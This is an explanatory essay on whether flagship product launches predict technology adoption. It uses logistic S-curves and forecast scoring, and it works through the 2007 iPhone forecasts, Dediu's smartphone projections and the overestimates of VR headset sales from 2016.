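# How well product launches predict the adoption of new technologies

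## What would it mean for a launch to predict adoption?

Technology adoption forecasting means estimating how many people or organisations will take up a new technology, and when. Much of it happens around a flagship launch, the release of a prominent product that many people see as opening or defining a category, as Apple's first iPhone did for the touchscreen smartphone in 2007. Analysts, journalists and the maker publish estimates of the next year's sales, or of the share of households that will own such a product by the end of the decade. Manufacturers and investors then plan around those estimates.

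Academic research on technology adoption grew out of studies of farming. Sociologists and economists traced how hybrid corn seed spread across the United States from the 1930s, and later researchers wrote equations to describe the pattern. The best known is the Bass model, which separates people who adopt independently from people who imitate earlier adopters. In this literature, adoption is when a person or organisation first takes up a technology, and penetration is the share of a stated population that has done so.

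A launch usefully predicts adoption if someone who knows only what the launch revealed can closely forecast a specific quantity for a specific population and date. Nobody can check a forecast that leaves out one of the three. The quantity is the hardest to choose, because there are so many things to count with a new product.

### From the announcement to the intended use

Take an invented product, the Tolk, an earpiece that translates conversations between people who share no language. Its maker ships a million units in the first year. Eighteen months after the launch, the counts are these:

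| Measure | Tolk |
| --- | --- |
| Announcement: people who joined the waiting list | 2,000,000 |
| Shipments: units sent to shops and distributors | 1,000,000 |
| Purchase: units in customers' hands | 700,000 |
| First use: people who set one up | 560,000 |
| Retention: first-time users still using it six months later | 224,000 (40%) |
| Active use: people who used it in the past week | 150,000 |
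| Intended use: people who translated a conversation with it in the past week | 30,000 |

An analyst who had forecast a million was exactly right about shipments, 43% too high about purchases, and more than thirty times too high about the use for which the maker built the thing. (Most of the weekly users listen to music on it.)

Retention and active use are easy to confuse. Retention follows one group of users over time, while active use counts everyone using the product at one moment, including newcomers. If 100,000 people start using a product each quarter and half of the existing users quit each quarter, active use rises from 100,000 to 150,000 to 175,000, even though only 25,000 of the first group remain by then. A maker with a large advertising budget can keep attracting new users at that rate for a while.

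Real products show the same gaps. Apple's stock in American sales channels had almost doubled by early January 2013, according to Counterpoint Research's *Apple Floors the Competition in the US during December 2013*, and the surplus slowed its sales growth over the next three months. In Asymco's *Updated US Smartphone Saturation Forecast*, the independent analyst Horace Dediu reported that Apple's cumulative sales of iPhones, iPads and other iOS devices had passed 700 million late in 2013, but estimated that only about 500 million were still in use. Some analysts were estimating sales of cheap Android tablets from shipments of screens and processors, a cruder proxy that Dediu warned against and likened to estimating car sales by adding up tyres.

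In organisations, the gap tends to open after the purchase. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) described an assimilation gap, in which firms acquire a technology widely but deploy it sparsely, so a curve of purchases overstates how far it has spread. Their definition, as Swanson quotes it, can apply to a gap between any two steps in the process. Similarly, Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no farmer planted all his corn acreage with hybrid seed on the first try, so the share of Iowa farmers who had tried the seed exceeded the share of Iowa's corn grown from it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of American firms used artificial intelligence in at least one business function around the end of 2025, and that 57% of those firms used it in three functions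 or fewer.

### What a forecast can be about

Two forecasters who agree on what to count may still be forecasting different things. One may be forecasting adoption of translation earpieces as a category, and the other adoption of a single brand, the Tolk. The category can grow even after the brand that started it disappears. Adoption of a brand can't exceed adoption of its category, so a forecast for the brand is subject to uncertainty about both the category and the competition.

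A forecast can also be about the ceiling, which is the number of people who will ever adopt a technology (diffusion researchers call it the market potential), or about when adoption will reach it. Dediu predicted both on Asymco in April 2012, when he wrote that sometime between 2017 and 2019 smartphones would become the only mobile phones Americans used. According to the surveys in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 96% of American adults owned a mobile phone in February 2019 and 81% owned a smartphone, so about 15% had only an older type. By 2026 the figures were 98% and 91%, so Dediu was nearly right about the ceiling, but his date was too early.

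The third choice is how far ahead to forecast. Forecasting adoption over the next year requires different knowledge from forecasting it over the next decade because of the shape of the adoption curve.

### The S-curve and the straight line

Penetration usually starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, which on a graph makes an S. Griliches found this shape almost everywhere that hybrid corn spread, and he summarised each region with three numbers: the date at which the spread began, its speed, and its ceiling. The simplest equation with this shape is the logistic:

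F/(1 − F) = exp(a + bt)

F is penetration as a share of the ceiling, t is time in years, a sets how early the curve starts, and b sets how fast it rises. The left side is the odds of adoption, meaning the number of eventual adopters who have already adopted divided by the number who have not. At half the ceiling the odds are 1, and at 90% of it they are 9. In the equation, the odds grow by the same factor every year. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the S-curve into a straight line, ln[F/(1 − F)] = a + bt. A region in Griliches's study went from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years if b was 1 and in eight years if b was 0.5.

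A straight line can be extended to make a forecast. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, showed that their model fitted a wide variety of cases in which a new technology replaced an old one. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, applied it to about 300 cases in energy. They assumed that a substitution that has reached a few percent will run to completion, and noted that two data points are enough to fix each line. Using only figures from 1900 to 1920, they reconstructed the world shares of wood, coal, oil and gas for the next fifty years, which included a depression and a war. They reported an error of about 7% for natural gas at the end of that period.

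The catch is in the definition of F. To plot the line at all, a forecaster must already have chosen the ceiling. Suppose 2% of households own a Tolk after one year and 5% after three. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% of households passes exactly through both points, and so does one with a ceiling of 10%:

| Year | Penetration if the ceiling is 100% | Penetration if the ceiling is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
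| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 12% | 8% |
| 14 | 91% | 10% |

In year four, the difference between the two might be too small for a household survey to detect. By year fourteen, one is nine times the other. The ceiling therefore hardly affects the one-year forecast, but the ten-year forecast is mostly a guess about how high the ceiling is.

History is only a loose guide to where adoption will level off. By 1959 hybrid seed covered close to 100% of the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but it had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where it was profitable only on better or irrigated land. Griliches added that better hybrids would raise these ceilings. Marchetti and colleagues observed that no energy source had ever filled the world market. The dominant ones peaked at 60% to 70% because a newer source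 arrived before they could fill it.

### Scoring a forecast

In December 2013 Dediu used the logistic line to make two forecasts, one for smartphones and one for the iPhone. Both can be checked against later data from Comscore, the audience-measurement company whose figures he had fitted. Smartphones made up 62.5% of the American mobile phone market in Comscore's latest survey at the time, and Dediu expected them to reach 90% by December 2016, as Elmer-DeWitt (2013) reported in *Android v. Apple*. Days later he used the same method to forecast 180 million American iPhone users by early 2017, as quoted in MacRumors' *iPhone Market Share Expected to Hit 68% in the United States* (2013). The 68% is a share of all 266 million Americans older than 13, not of smartphone owners.

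Comscore found that 81% of mobile phone owners had smartphones in December 2016. Its *U.S. iPhone Ownership Reaches All-Time High on Strength of iPhone 7* (2017) reported 85.8 million iPhone owners aged 13 and over for the same quarter. As a baseline for the brand, iPhone in Canada's *Horace Dediu* put Apple's share at 40.6% of 149.2 million smartphone owners in late 2013, or about 61 million people.

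| | Smartphone penetration | iPhone owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level in late 2013 | 62.5% | 61 million |
| Forecast | 90% | 180 million |
| Outcome in late 2016 | 81% | 85.8 million |
| Forecast divided by outcome | 1.11 | 2.10 |
| Error of the forecast | 9 points | 94 million |
| Error of "no change" | 18.5 points | 25 million |

The basic score is the ratio of forecast to outcome. A ratio of 1 is perfect, 2 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half. With many forecasts to compare, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Ratios scattered on both sides of 1 are noise, but if most fall on the same side, the forecasts are biased and a reader can correct for that.

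The last row compares each forecast with a baseline that assumes nothing will change. Dediu's category forecast had half the baseline's error, but his brand forecast had almost four times as much.

Most of the difference comes from arithmetic. Dediu had noticed that the iPhone's line ran parallel to the line for smartphones as a whole, with the iPhone's odds always about 0.21 times the category's. When smartphones reach 91% of the population, their odds are about 10, so the iPhone's are 2.1 to 1, or 68% of the population. But by the same rule, when 99% of people have smartphones, 95% of the population has an iPhone. If the lines stay parallel, the brand has the same ceiling as the category, which leaves nothing for its competitors. Marchetti and colleagues had run into this problem in 1978. Market shares must add up to one, so competing technologies cannot all follow logistic lines. Apple's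 share of American smartphone subscribers rose slowly to 44.6% by January 2017, according to Comscore.

The category forecast looks worse when scored by date. On Comscore's data, the odds of owning a smartphone rose 2.3-fold between December 2011 and October 2013, and 2.3-fold again by December 2015, when Comscore (2016) reported penetration of 79.3%. After this nearly steady growth, the odds rose by just 11% in 2016. Pew found that 77% of adults had a smartphone in November 2016 and 95% had some mobile phone, so 81% of phone owners had a smartphone, matching Comscore's figure. The same calculation gives 88% in February 2021 and 93% in September 2023. Pew switched from telephone to web and post between those two surveys, so we can't date exactly when smartphones reached the forecast level. A forecast that was 11% too high was therefore between four and seven years early, because adoption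 rises so slowly near its ceiling that a small error in level corresponds to a large error in timing.

These scores are meaningful only if the forecast and the outcome count the same thing. Dediu's 68% forecast for the iPhone was a share of everyone older than 13. The actual share was about 32%, so the forecast was 2.1 times too high. Comparing it with Apple's 44.6% share of smartphone subscribers would make it look only 1.5 times too high.

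A forecast of adoption should be checked against the same measure it was based on, as surveys of AI use by American firms show. Early in 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI half a year later, and the rate the bureau measured at mid-year matched those plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A forecast of no change would have been about 7%. In November 2025, the bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording. A forecast of 15% for the end of that year would have been 50% too high under the old question and a little too low under the new one. In the half-year to May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI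 within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Those plans can be checked only against answers to the new question.

### Why remembered cases mislead

People who argue about forecasts tend to cite launches that became famous after their outcomes were known. Suppose companies launch a hundred products, each forecast to reach mass use, and ten do. A decade later, people remember those ten and five failures that were unusually expensive or funny. From memory, they would put the success rate at two thirds, when it was one in ten. Someone who collects examples of failures would underestimate the rate.

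People also remember forecasters selectively. A commentator who dismissed a product that later sold in the hundreds of millions gets quoted for decades, while equally scornful commentators who were right go unquoted because nobody remembers the products they dismissed. Jerker Denrell, who studied how managers learn from other companies, described a related habit to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004): people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same and the outcome owed much to chance.

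The usual way to avoid selection bias is to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as every forecast in an analyst firm's annual reports, or every product that one trade fair featured in a given year. These cases form a reference class, and their outcomes give a starting estimate for the next case. Smartphones, virtual reality headsets, smart glasses, voice assistants and chatbots are not a reference class because they are all famous, so the share of them that succeeded can't be used to estimate the odds of success for launches in general. They are useful as detailed cases because each has dated forecasts that can be compared with dated counts to find the step at which the two diverged.

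## Did anyone at the iPhone's launch foresee how smartphones would spread?

Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it in the United States on 29 June. Over the next few years, sales were closer to what one famous doubter had predicted than to what one famous enthusiast had. Apple had sold more than a billion iPhones by the tenth anniversary, according to its *iPhone at ten* (2017), and people now quote the doubters of 2007 to show how badly experts can misjudge a new product.

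### The forecasts of 2007

Apple's own goal was modest. At the announcement, chief executive Steve Jobs said the company would try to "grab 1% market share" in 2008, the iPhone's first full year on the market, and the slide behind him read "10M units". Elmer-DeWitt (2008) explained in *Apple’s new target* that 10 million was about 1% of the nearly 1 billion mobile phones sold worldwide in 2006. Apple later confirmed that Jobs had meant calendar year 2008 alone.

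Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, notoriously told *USA Today* at the end of April 2007 that there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". *iPhone 10th Anniversary* (Pressman, 2017) ends the quotation there, but Ballmer went on to give a number, which *Dumb iPhone predictions* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) includes. He said he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60% to 80% of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year than have the 2% or 3% that Apple might get. Apple's share would be 26 to 39 million iPhones a year, roughly three to four times its own goal. Ballmer gave no date, and Jobs had spoken of 1% as a start, so Ballmer's estimate is compatible with Apple's goal.

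The best-known optimist was Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray. On 7 June, The Mac Observer's *Analyst* (2007) reported his forecast that Apple would sell 3.2 million iPhones in 2007, 12.4 million in 2008 and 45 million in 2009. Only the 2009 figure was unusual. AppleInsider described his numbers for 2007 and 2008 as in line with the Wall Street consensus, so analysts typically expected Apple to beat its goal.

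That is hard to reconcile with BetaNews' *The iPhone is 10 years old*, in which a former sceptic recalls an "overwhelming consensus" that 10 million was a crazy target. He may be remembering other columnists. He cites The Register, a technology news site, which had argued that Apple could not reach 10 million at such a high price. Unlike The Register, most of the sceptics quoted today made claims too vague to score. Michael Kanellos of CNET wrote in December 2006 that Apple's phone would "largely fail", and Gundeep Hora of CoolTechZone called it a "temporary novelty". Elmer-DeWitt took his examples from a list of the dumbest things people had said about the iPhone, so they can't show how common such opinions were.

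### How the forecasts scored

The market-research firm Gartner counts phones sold to customers and reports both units and market share. Gartner (2010) put worldwide sales of all mobile phones at 1,222 million in 2008 and 1,211 million in 2009. THE Journal's *Android Climbs to No. 2 Smart Phone Slot* (2011) reproduces Gartner's table with Apple's sales for 2009 and 2010. In 2013, Apple sold 150.8 million phones in a market of about 1.8 billion (Gartner, 2014).

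| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, January 2007 | iPhones sold in 2008 | 10 million | Over 10 million | Below 1 |
| Munster, June 2007 | iPhones sold in 2009 | 45 million | 24.9 million | 1.8 |
| Ballmer, April 2007 | iPhone's share of all phones, no date | 2% to 3% | 2.1% in 2009 | 1.2 |
| | | | 2.9% in 2010 | 0.9 |
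| | | | 8.3% in 2013 | 0.3 |

(The ratios for Ballmer use 2.5%, the middle of his range.)

Apple shipped its 10 millionth iPhone of 2008 by October. The market had grown by then, so 1% of it was 12.2 million phones, and the October count doesn't show whether Apple also reached that number.

For 2009, Ballmer was more accurate than Munster, whose forecast of 45 million iPhones would have been 3.7% of the market. Munster had expected the iPhone to take 7% of sales in North America and 2.8% elsewhere, but its actual worldwide share was below 2.8%. Apple passed his sales forecast about a year late, selling 46.6 million iPhones in 2010.

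Ballmer's estimate later proved too low. Even at 3% of 1.3 billion phones a year, Apple would have needed more than 25 years to sell a billion. His hopes for Microsoft were much further off. In 2010 customers bought 12.4 million phones running its software, less than 1% of all phones sold.

None of these forecasts was about how smartphones as a category would spread. Smartphones had already been on sale for years when the iPhone launched. On Asymco, Horace Dediu dates their spread in the United States to 2004 or 2005, when BlackBerry and Treo phones became widely available, and some models were in production by 2001 or earlier. In an interview from around the time of the launch, published by Microsoft, Ballmer expected to sell about 20 million Windows Mobile devices in a year, twice Apple's goal for 2008. Still, according to Comscore, only 6% of Americans had a smartphone in 2007.

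The iPhone made up 14% of smartphones sold worldwide in 2009, and about 16% in both 2010 and 2013. Even a perfect forecast of iPhone sales would have left out about five-sixths of the smartphones sold in those years.

### What changed after the launch

The first change was the price. The original models cost $499 and $599. In 2008 Apple released a second model, the iPhone 3G, from $199 with a contract, and sales "went into overdrive", as Pressman and Rapp put it in *The iPhone Decade* (2017). The contract made that price possible, because a mobile operator that subsidises a phone pays part of its price up front and recovers the money through the customer's monthly bill. Ballmer had called the original iPhone a "$500 subsidized item". An existing subsidy would have left less room for a price cut, but MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007) pointed out that the subsidy was his assumption.

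Subsidies may have helped other smartphones too. In July 2010, 26.6% of phone users in the five largest EU countries had a smartphone, compared with 22.8% in the United States. By March 2013, the figures were 57% and 58%. Asymco's *When will the European Union Five reach smartphone saturation?* (2013) credits American operators' subsidies with helping to close the gap. The timing is consistent with this, but a comparison of two markets can't separate the effect of subsidies from that of their other differences.

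A year after the launch, Apple opened the App Store, which let iPhone owners install programs written by other companies. Someone deciding in June 2007 whether the iPhone was worth $500 was judging a phone, a music player and a web browser, while a buyer a few years later could also get games, WhatsApp and Uber.

Android, Google's phone operating system, did the most to expand the smartphone market. Google let many manufacturers use it and worked with many mobile operators, so customers had a wide choice of designs, including cheaper ones. Sales of Android phones rose from 6.8 million in 2009 to 67.2 million in 2010. Total smartphone sales grew by 124 million that year, and Android accounted for almost half of the increase. The iPhone contributed about 22 million, less than the 31 million from Symbian, the older system used on Nokia's phones. By 2016 Android ran on more than five out of six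 smartphones sold, according to Pressman and Rapp.

### What a forecaster could have known in June 2007

A fall in price was foreseeable. Munster's forecast assumed that the average price would drop from $542 in 2007 to $338 in 2009. The technology blogger Gruber (2007), replying to Ballmer that May, pointed out that $499 and $599 were only the starting prices of the original models. Observers could just as reasonably have guessed that Apple would sell the iPhone in more countries and through more operators. ITPro's *Mobile sales soar as Nokia share falls* attributes most of the iPhone's growth in 2010 to new countries and the end of exclusive deals with single operators.

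The App Store was much harder to foresee, because Jobs himself had at first resisted the idea. Android was harder still. *Symbian and Microsoft comment on Android in November 2007* (Weintraub, 2011) recounts how Ballmer and Nigel Clifford, the head of Symbian, both dismissed it even that November, when they could discuss it publicly. An outsider might have guessed that somebody would make a cheaper rival to the iPhone, but not when it would appear or how many would sell.

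The Harvard professor Clayton Christensen, known for his theory of disruptive innovation, did consider competition. In June 2007 he said his theory predicted that Apple would fail because existing phone makers were "heavily motivated to beat" the iPhone. He was right that competition would be fierce, but much of it came through a company that had not been selling phones, and Apple prospered anyway.

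Munster's case is more troubling for forecasters because he got most of the causes right. In March 2008 he set out how Apple would reach 45 million, as Fortune's *Analyst* (2008) reported. He expected Apple to release a 3G model within six months, offer versions at $200 to $300 by January 2009, enter new countries and add features such as games. Apple then did much of this, with a starting price of $199, just below his range, but his forecast was still 1.8 times the actual figure.

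He could not tell from his list of causes how fast sales would respond to them, so he looked to the iPod, Apple's music player, whose sales had grown by 409% in a year during its breakout period. He assumed growth of a little over 300% for the iPhone, which would have quadrupled its sales. Sales in 2009 were less than two and a half times those in 2008. He had checked his growth rate against only one earlier Apple product, which he chose after it had become a hit.

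### Dediu's forecasts after take-off

When Dediu made his forecasts in 2012 and 2013, smartphones had clearly taken off, and low prices, app stores and Android phones had already arrived. He could fit a logistic curve to several years of Comscore surveys. Even so, his forecast of 90% adoption at the end of 2016 was 11% too high, and his iPhone forecast was more than twice the actual figure.

Other surveys support the conclusion about smartphones as a whole. Although they cover slightly different populations, all of them put adoption below 90% a year or more after Dediu's date. Pew Research Center found that 77% of American adults had a smartphone in January 2018. Deloitte's *2018 Global Mobile Consumer Survey* (2018) found 82% in 2017 and 85% in 2018.

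In October 2013 Dediu forecast that the "late majority" of Americans would have finished adopting smartphones by November 2015, which in the standard division of adopters means 84% adoption. Comscore measured 79.3% in December 2015, so the forecast was 6% too high. He had expected 59 million more Americans to take up smartphones in those two years, but the actual increase was about 48 million.

Dediu expected the rise to continue because he saw "no discernible slowing," as he wrote on Asymco in May 2014, when penetration was 68.8%. In the latest month's figures, about 2.8 million Americans had become smartphone users, compared with 3.0 million a year earlier and 2.0 million the year before that. But the inflow of new users would be steady near the middle of an S-curve whether it later levels off at 80% or at 100%. During 2016, the inflow fell to under half a million a month.

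Asymco (2014) based the forecast on its view that when a technology serves an obvious need, universal adoption is "a certainty" and only the speed is unknown. Comscore doubted that many of the Americans who still had older phones at the end of 2016 would ever switch unless the new phone was free and their monthly bill did not rise. Later surveys partly support both views. Smartphone ownership among adults rose above 90%, but Pew found that it stayed at 91% from 2024 to 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it was 79% in 2026, and another 14% had a mobile phone that was not a smartphone.

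Dediu's iPhone forecast of 180 million was 36% too high even against a generous estimate. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a survey firm, estimated that Americans had 132 million iPhones in use in December 2016, far more than Comscore's 85.8 million owners. MacRumors' *iPhone Ownership Reaches All-Time High in United States* (2017) notes that the higher figure was extrapolated from a survey of 500 Apple customers and had no age limit. It also counts phones, and one person can have two.

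For his forecast to come true, about three-quarters of American smartphone users would have needed an iPhone by early 2017, up from 40.6% in late 2013. Apple's share had risen by about four points in the ten months before he made the forecast, but it took more than three years to rise another four. It barely changed between 2014 and 2016, going from 42.3% to 43.5%, according to data from the research firm eMarketer reported by Reisinger (2016).

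According to ITPro, Gartner had already observed early in 2011 that Android was targeting the mass market and Apple was not. People who adopt late tend to be more sensitive to price, so Apple was likely to find the remaining buyers harder to win than the earlier ones. A line fitted to Apple's past growth does not account for this difference between buyers.

Like Dediu, the research firm IHS iSuppli misjudged a brand after take-off. In January 2012 it forecast that Microsoft's Windows Phone would be the second most popular smartphone system in 2015, largely because Nokia had backed it. At the end of 2015 Windows Phone had 1% of the market, according to Pressman.

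### Why extrapolation was the easier task

Dediu's forecast for the category succeeded partly because he made it late. In October 2013, 62.5% of American phone owners already had a smartphone, and penetration can't exceed 100%. Anyone who assumed it wouldn't fall would therefore have forecast a figure for December 2016 within 23% of the outcome. In July 2013, Fortune (2013) asked whether the market was already saturated at 60%. A reader who decided that it was would have missed the growth still to come, but their forecast would have been only 26% too low.

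In June 2007 the possible range started at 6%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, growth from that level reaches 52% by the end of 2016 if the curve's speed, b, is 0.3 a year, and 95% if b is 0.6. Dediu estimated a speed of about 0.53 by fitting a curve to surveys that began in late 2009. Someone watching Jobs on stage in 2007 would have had to guess the speed and judge whether touchscreen phones would become cheap and useful enough for most people to want one.

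## Why did forecasts for virtual reality headsets come out so far too high?

A virtual reality (VR) headset covers the eyes and shows a computer-generated scene that moves as the wearer's head turns. An augmented reality (AR) headset adds digital images to the wearer's view of the real world, and a mixed reality headset can do both. The VR headsets that went on sale in 2016 included Facebook's Oculus Rift, the HTC Vive and Sony's PlayStation VR. The Rift cost $600 and needed a gaming PC. Samsung's Gear VR, launched late in 2015, cost $99 and used a Samsung phone as its screen.

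Forecasters in 2016 had very little sales history to go on, like the people who watched Apple announce the iPhone. Several still published figures for 2020 or 2025, and those were at least four times too high.

### One year ahead and four years ahead

IDC, a research firm that counts shipments of electronic devices, published its first headset forecast in April 2016. It expected makers to ship 9.6 million VR headsets that year and more than 110 million VR and AR headsets in 2020 (MediaBUZZ, 2016). The forecast included the Gear VR but not Google Cardboard, a phone holder with no electronics. IDC's *Worldwide Augmented and Virtual Reality Headset Market Expected to Grow*, from March 2017, gave a forecast of 99.4 million for 2021.

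SuperData, a games industry research firm, expected 7.2 million VR headsets to be sold in 2016, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Superdata downgrades VR forecast again* (2016). The boldest forecast came from another research firm, Tractica, which expected consumers to buy more than 200 million headsets by 2020, according to Gaudiosi's *Over 200 Million VR Headsets to be Sold by 2020* (2016).

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
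| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC, April 2016 | VR headsets shipped in 2016 | 9.6 million | 9.2 million | 1.04 |
| IDC, April 2016 | VR and AR headsets shipped in 2020 | Over 110 million | 5.8 million | 19 |
| IDC, March 2017 | VR and AR headsets shipped in 2021 | 99.4 million | 11.2 million | 8.9 |
| SuperData, 2016 | VR headsets shipped in 2016 | 7.2 million | 6.3 million | 1.1 |
| SuperData, 2016 | PlayStation VRs sold in 2016 | 2.6 million | Under 1 million | Over 2.6 |
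| Tractica, January 2016 | Consumer headsets sold by 2020, in total | Over 200 million | Under 50 million | Over 4 |

This section compares each firm's forecasts for 2016 with that firm's own later count, and the counts differ. Display Daily's *Worldwide Shipments of Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality Headsets* (2017) reproduces IDC's count of 9.2 million VR headsets for 2016. *VR Sales Numbers Are Wet Blanket on Adoption Hopes* (Roberts, 2017) gives SuperData's count of 6.3 million. Outcomes for later years come from IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*, which reports growth of 92.1% that year and implies shipments of about 5.8 million in 2020.

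The outcome given for Tractica's forecast is an upper limit on actual shipments. IDC (2025) described 2021 as the market's peak, so makers can't have shipped more than about 50 million headsets from 2016 to 2020.

In late November 2016, SuperData cut its forecast for PlayStation VR sales that year from 2.6 million to 745,000. When headlines called the sales disappointing, Road to VR's *What VR Headset Makers (not analysts) Have Actually Said About Sales Expectations* blamed the forecast rather than the headset. According to Road to VR, Sony had sold nearly a million by early 2017, but that count includes sales made after the end of 2016, so it can't show whether 745,000 was right. SuperData's forecasts for the other headsets can't be checked either. It had expected sales of 3.5 million Gear VRs and 1.1 million Rifts and Vives, but Samsung's figure of 5 million Gear VRs covers all sales since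 launch, and HTC would say only that it had sold "much more" than 140,000 Vives.

IDC's 2016 forecast was easier to make than it looks, because by April the firm knew most of the prices and launch dates. The forecast also included many Gear VRs that Samsung gave away to people who pre-ordered its phones. The number of giveaways depended on Samsung's phone sales and marketing budget, so a forecaster could predict it without knowing whether anyone wanted VR.

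Reaching 110 million in 2020 required shipments to grow by 84% a year for four years. The March 2017 forecast needed 58% a year for five years, and the actual rate was about 2%. Someone who had simply assumed that the 10.1 million headsets IDC then counted for 2016 would be repeated in 2021 would have been 10% too low. (In 2007, the same assumption would have missed the whole rise of the smartphone.)

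AR explains only part of the error. In June 2017, IDC forecast that AR headset shipments would grow from about 160,000 in 2016 to 24.6 million in 2021. But its 2021 forecast for VR alone, 67.1 million, was six times the number of AR and VR headsets that makers shipped that year. By October, IDC had cut its combined forecast for 2021 to 81.2 million. It also expected shipments of 13.7 million in 2017, which was at least 22% too high even though less than three months of the year remained.

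### Goldman Sachs and its lowest scenario

In January 2016 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a base-case forecast that makers would ship 125 million VR and AR headsets in 2025 and earn $45 billion from them, an average of $360 each. Buyers would spend another $35 billion on software, a third of it on video games. The bank also forecast hardware revenue of $110 billion if people adopted the technology faster and $15 billion if they adopted it more slowly. Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), a summary for the public, mentioned only the combined base case of $80 billion.

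The number of headsets shipped in 2025 depends on what counts as one. *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025) gives growth rates that imply about 3.9 million VR and mixed reality headsets. The research firm Omdia also counts glasses with displays, and its figures in Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026* imply about 7 million. IDC's total, which includes glasses without displays, was 14.5 million. Goldman's forecast of 125 million was about 32, 18 and 9 times these figures, respectively.

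Even the lowest scenario, $15 billion, was too high. AllMind AI's *Apple, Meta ship significantly fewer VR headsets in 2025* put 2024 revenue at $2.9 billion for Meta's Quest headsets and $1.4 billion for Apple's Vision Pro, which together made up about 80% of shipments. Quests sold for about $520 on average, but even if every one of Omdia's 7 million devices in 2025 had cost $1,000, revenue would have been $7 billion, less than half of the lowest scenario.

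Software did better than hardware. In September 2025, IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* forecast that spending on apps, services and related technologies would reach nearly $12 billion that year, compared with $8 billion for software in Goldman's lowest scenario. But IDC's category is probably broader, and hardware and software together still fall short of Goldman's minimum of $23 billion.

Goldman compared its hardware scenarios with the markets for other devices. The highest was about the size of the notebook PC market ($111 billion), and the lowest was slightly bigger than the game console market ($14 billion). So no scenario had headsets selling worse than consoles, even though the bank expected games to be the first consumer use.

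### Borrowing the smartphone's curve

Goldman did assume, as it said, "far slower adoption than smartphones or tablets". On its chart, the line for headsets runs well below the lines for smartphone shipments from 2004 and tablet shipments from 2010. Customers bought nearly 300 million smartphones in 2010, six years into the series, while Goldman expected fewer than half as many headsets after ten years.

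But both products on the chart were already enormous successes, and almost any forecast looks cautious beside them. The chart had no line for a device that sold poorly, such as the VR equipment of about fifteen years earlier, which Roberts called a fad that fizzled. Gene Munster had made a similar mistake when he based his iPhone forecast on the iPod.

Smartphones also had a much larger potential market, because nearly everyone in rich countries already carried a mobile phone that a smartphone could replace. Headsets didn't replace anything people carried, and most of their early buyers were gamers. Roberts reported that they used VR games about 40 times a month on average, while most other people lacked a compelling reason to buy. Nine years later, IDC found that games still accounted for much of the spending on headset software and services, although people spent more hours watching YouTube.

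Tractica's forecast of 200 million headsets was hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. It expected 96.4 million of the devices shipped by 2020 to be phone-based, which left more than 100 million for consoles, PCs and everything else. Yet its managing director, Clint Wheelock, thought perhaps 10% to 15% of the 36 million PlayStation 4 owners at the time would want Sony's headset, or about 5 million. He expected the first buyers of the Rift to be a small group of hardcore gamers.

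Forecasters expected falling prices to attract more buyers. Gaudiosi reported that Tractica assumed prices would fall about 15% a year, which would have taken a $600 headset to $313 by 2020. Goldman pointed to PCs, tablets, smartphones and televisions, whose prices had fallen by 5% to 13% a year. Cheaper headsets helped for a while, and IDC cited the accessible price of Meta's Quest 2 as one reason for the company's lead in 2021. But by December 2022, IDC (2022) was citing rising prices as a reason to cut its forecasts.

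The free Gear VRs also inflated the 2016 total from which forecasters projected growth, even though accepting a free headset was no sign that someone would ever pay for one. Jitesh Ubrani, an analyst at IDC, warned in March 2017 that cheap headsets might disappoint first-time users and hold the technology back. In the same release, IDC forecast growth of 58% a year. Shipments fell when phone-based viewers lost popularity, and by 2020 they were well below the 2016 level.

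Evidence about continued use is thin because companies rarely published it. Oculus, which developed the Gear VR with Samsung, said in May 2016 that a million people used it each month. Samsung's figure of 5 million headsets dates from the following January, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a retention rate. Early forecasts could easily have missed how continued use affects shipments. People who rely on their smartphones replace them every few years, which keeps shipments high even after most people have one. Someone who has stopped using a headset has no reason to replace it, so the maker must keep finding new customers just to keep sales steady.

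The surveys also contained warning signs. According to GamesIndustry.biz, about 13 million Americans said they intended to buy a headset in 2016, twice the number that SuperData later counted for the whole world. Half of Americans had no interest in VR or did not know about it, and only 28% had heard of PlayStation VR, the best-known headset.

### What the makers expected

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, also compared headsets with smartphones, but he drew a much more modest conclusion. Asked in late 2015 about the Rift's coming launch, he said the first BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had each sold "in the hundreds of thousands" in their first year, and that Facebook was thinking about VR in the same way. Facebook did not publish the Rift's sales, so his estimate can't be checked against them. The estimate is consistent with SuperData's forecast of 1.1 million for the Rift and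 Vive combined.

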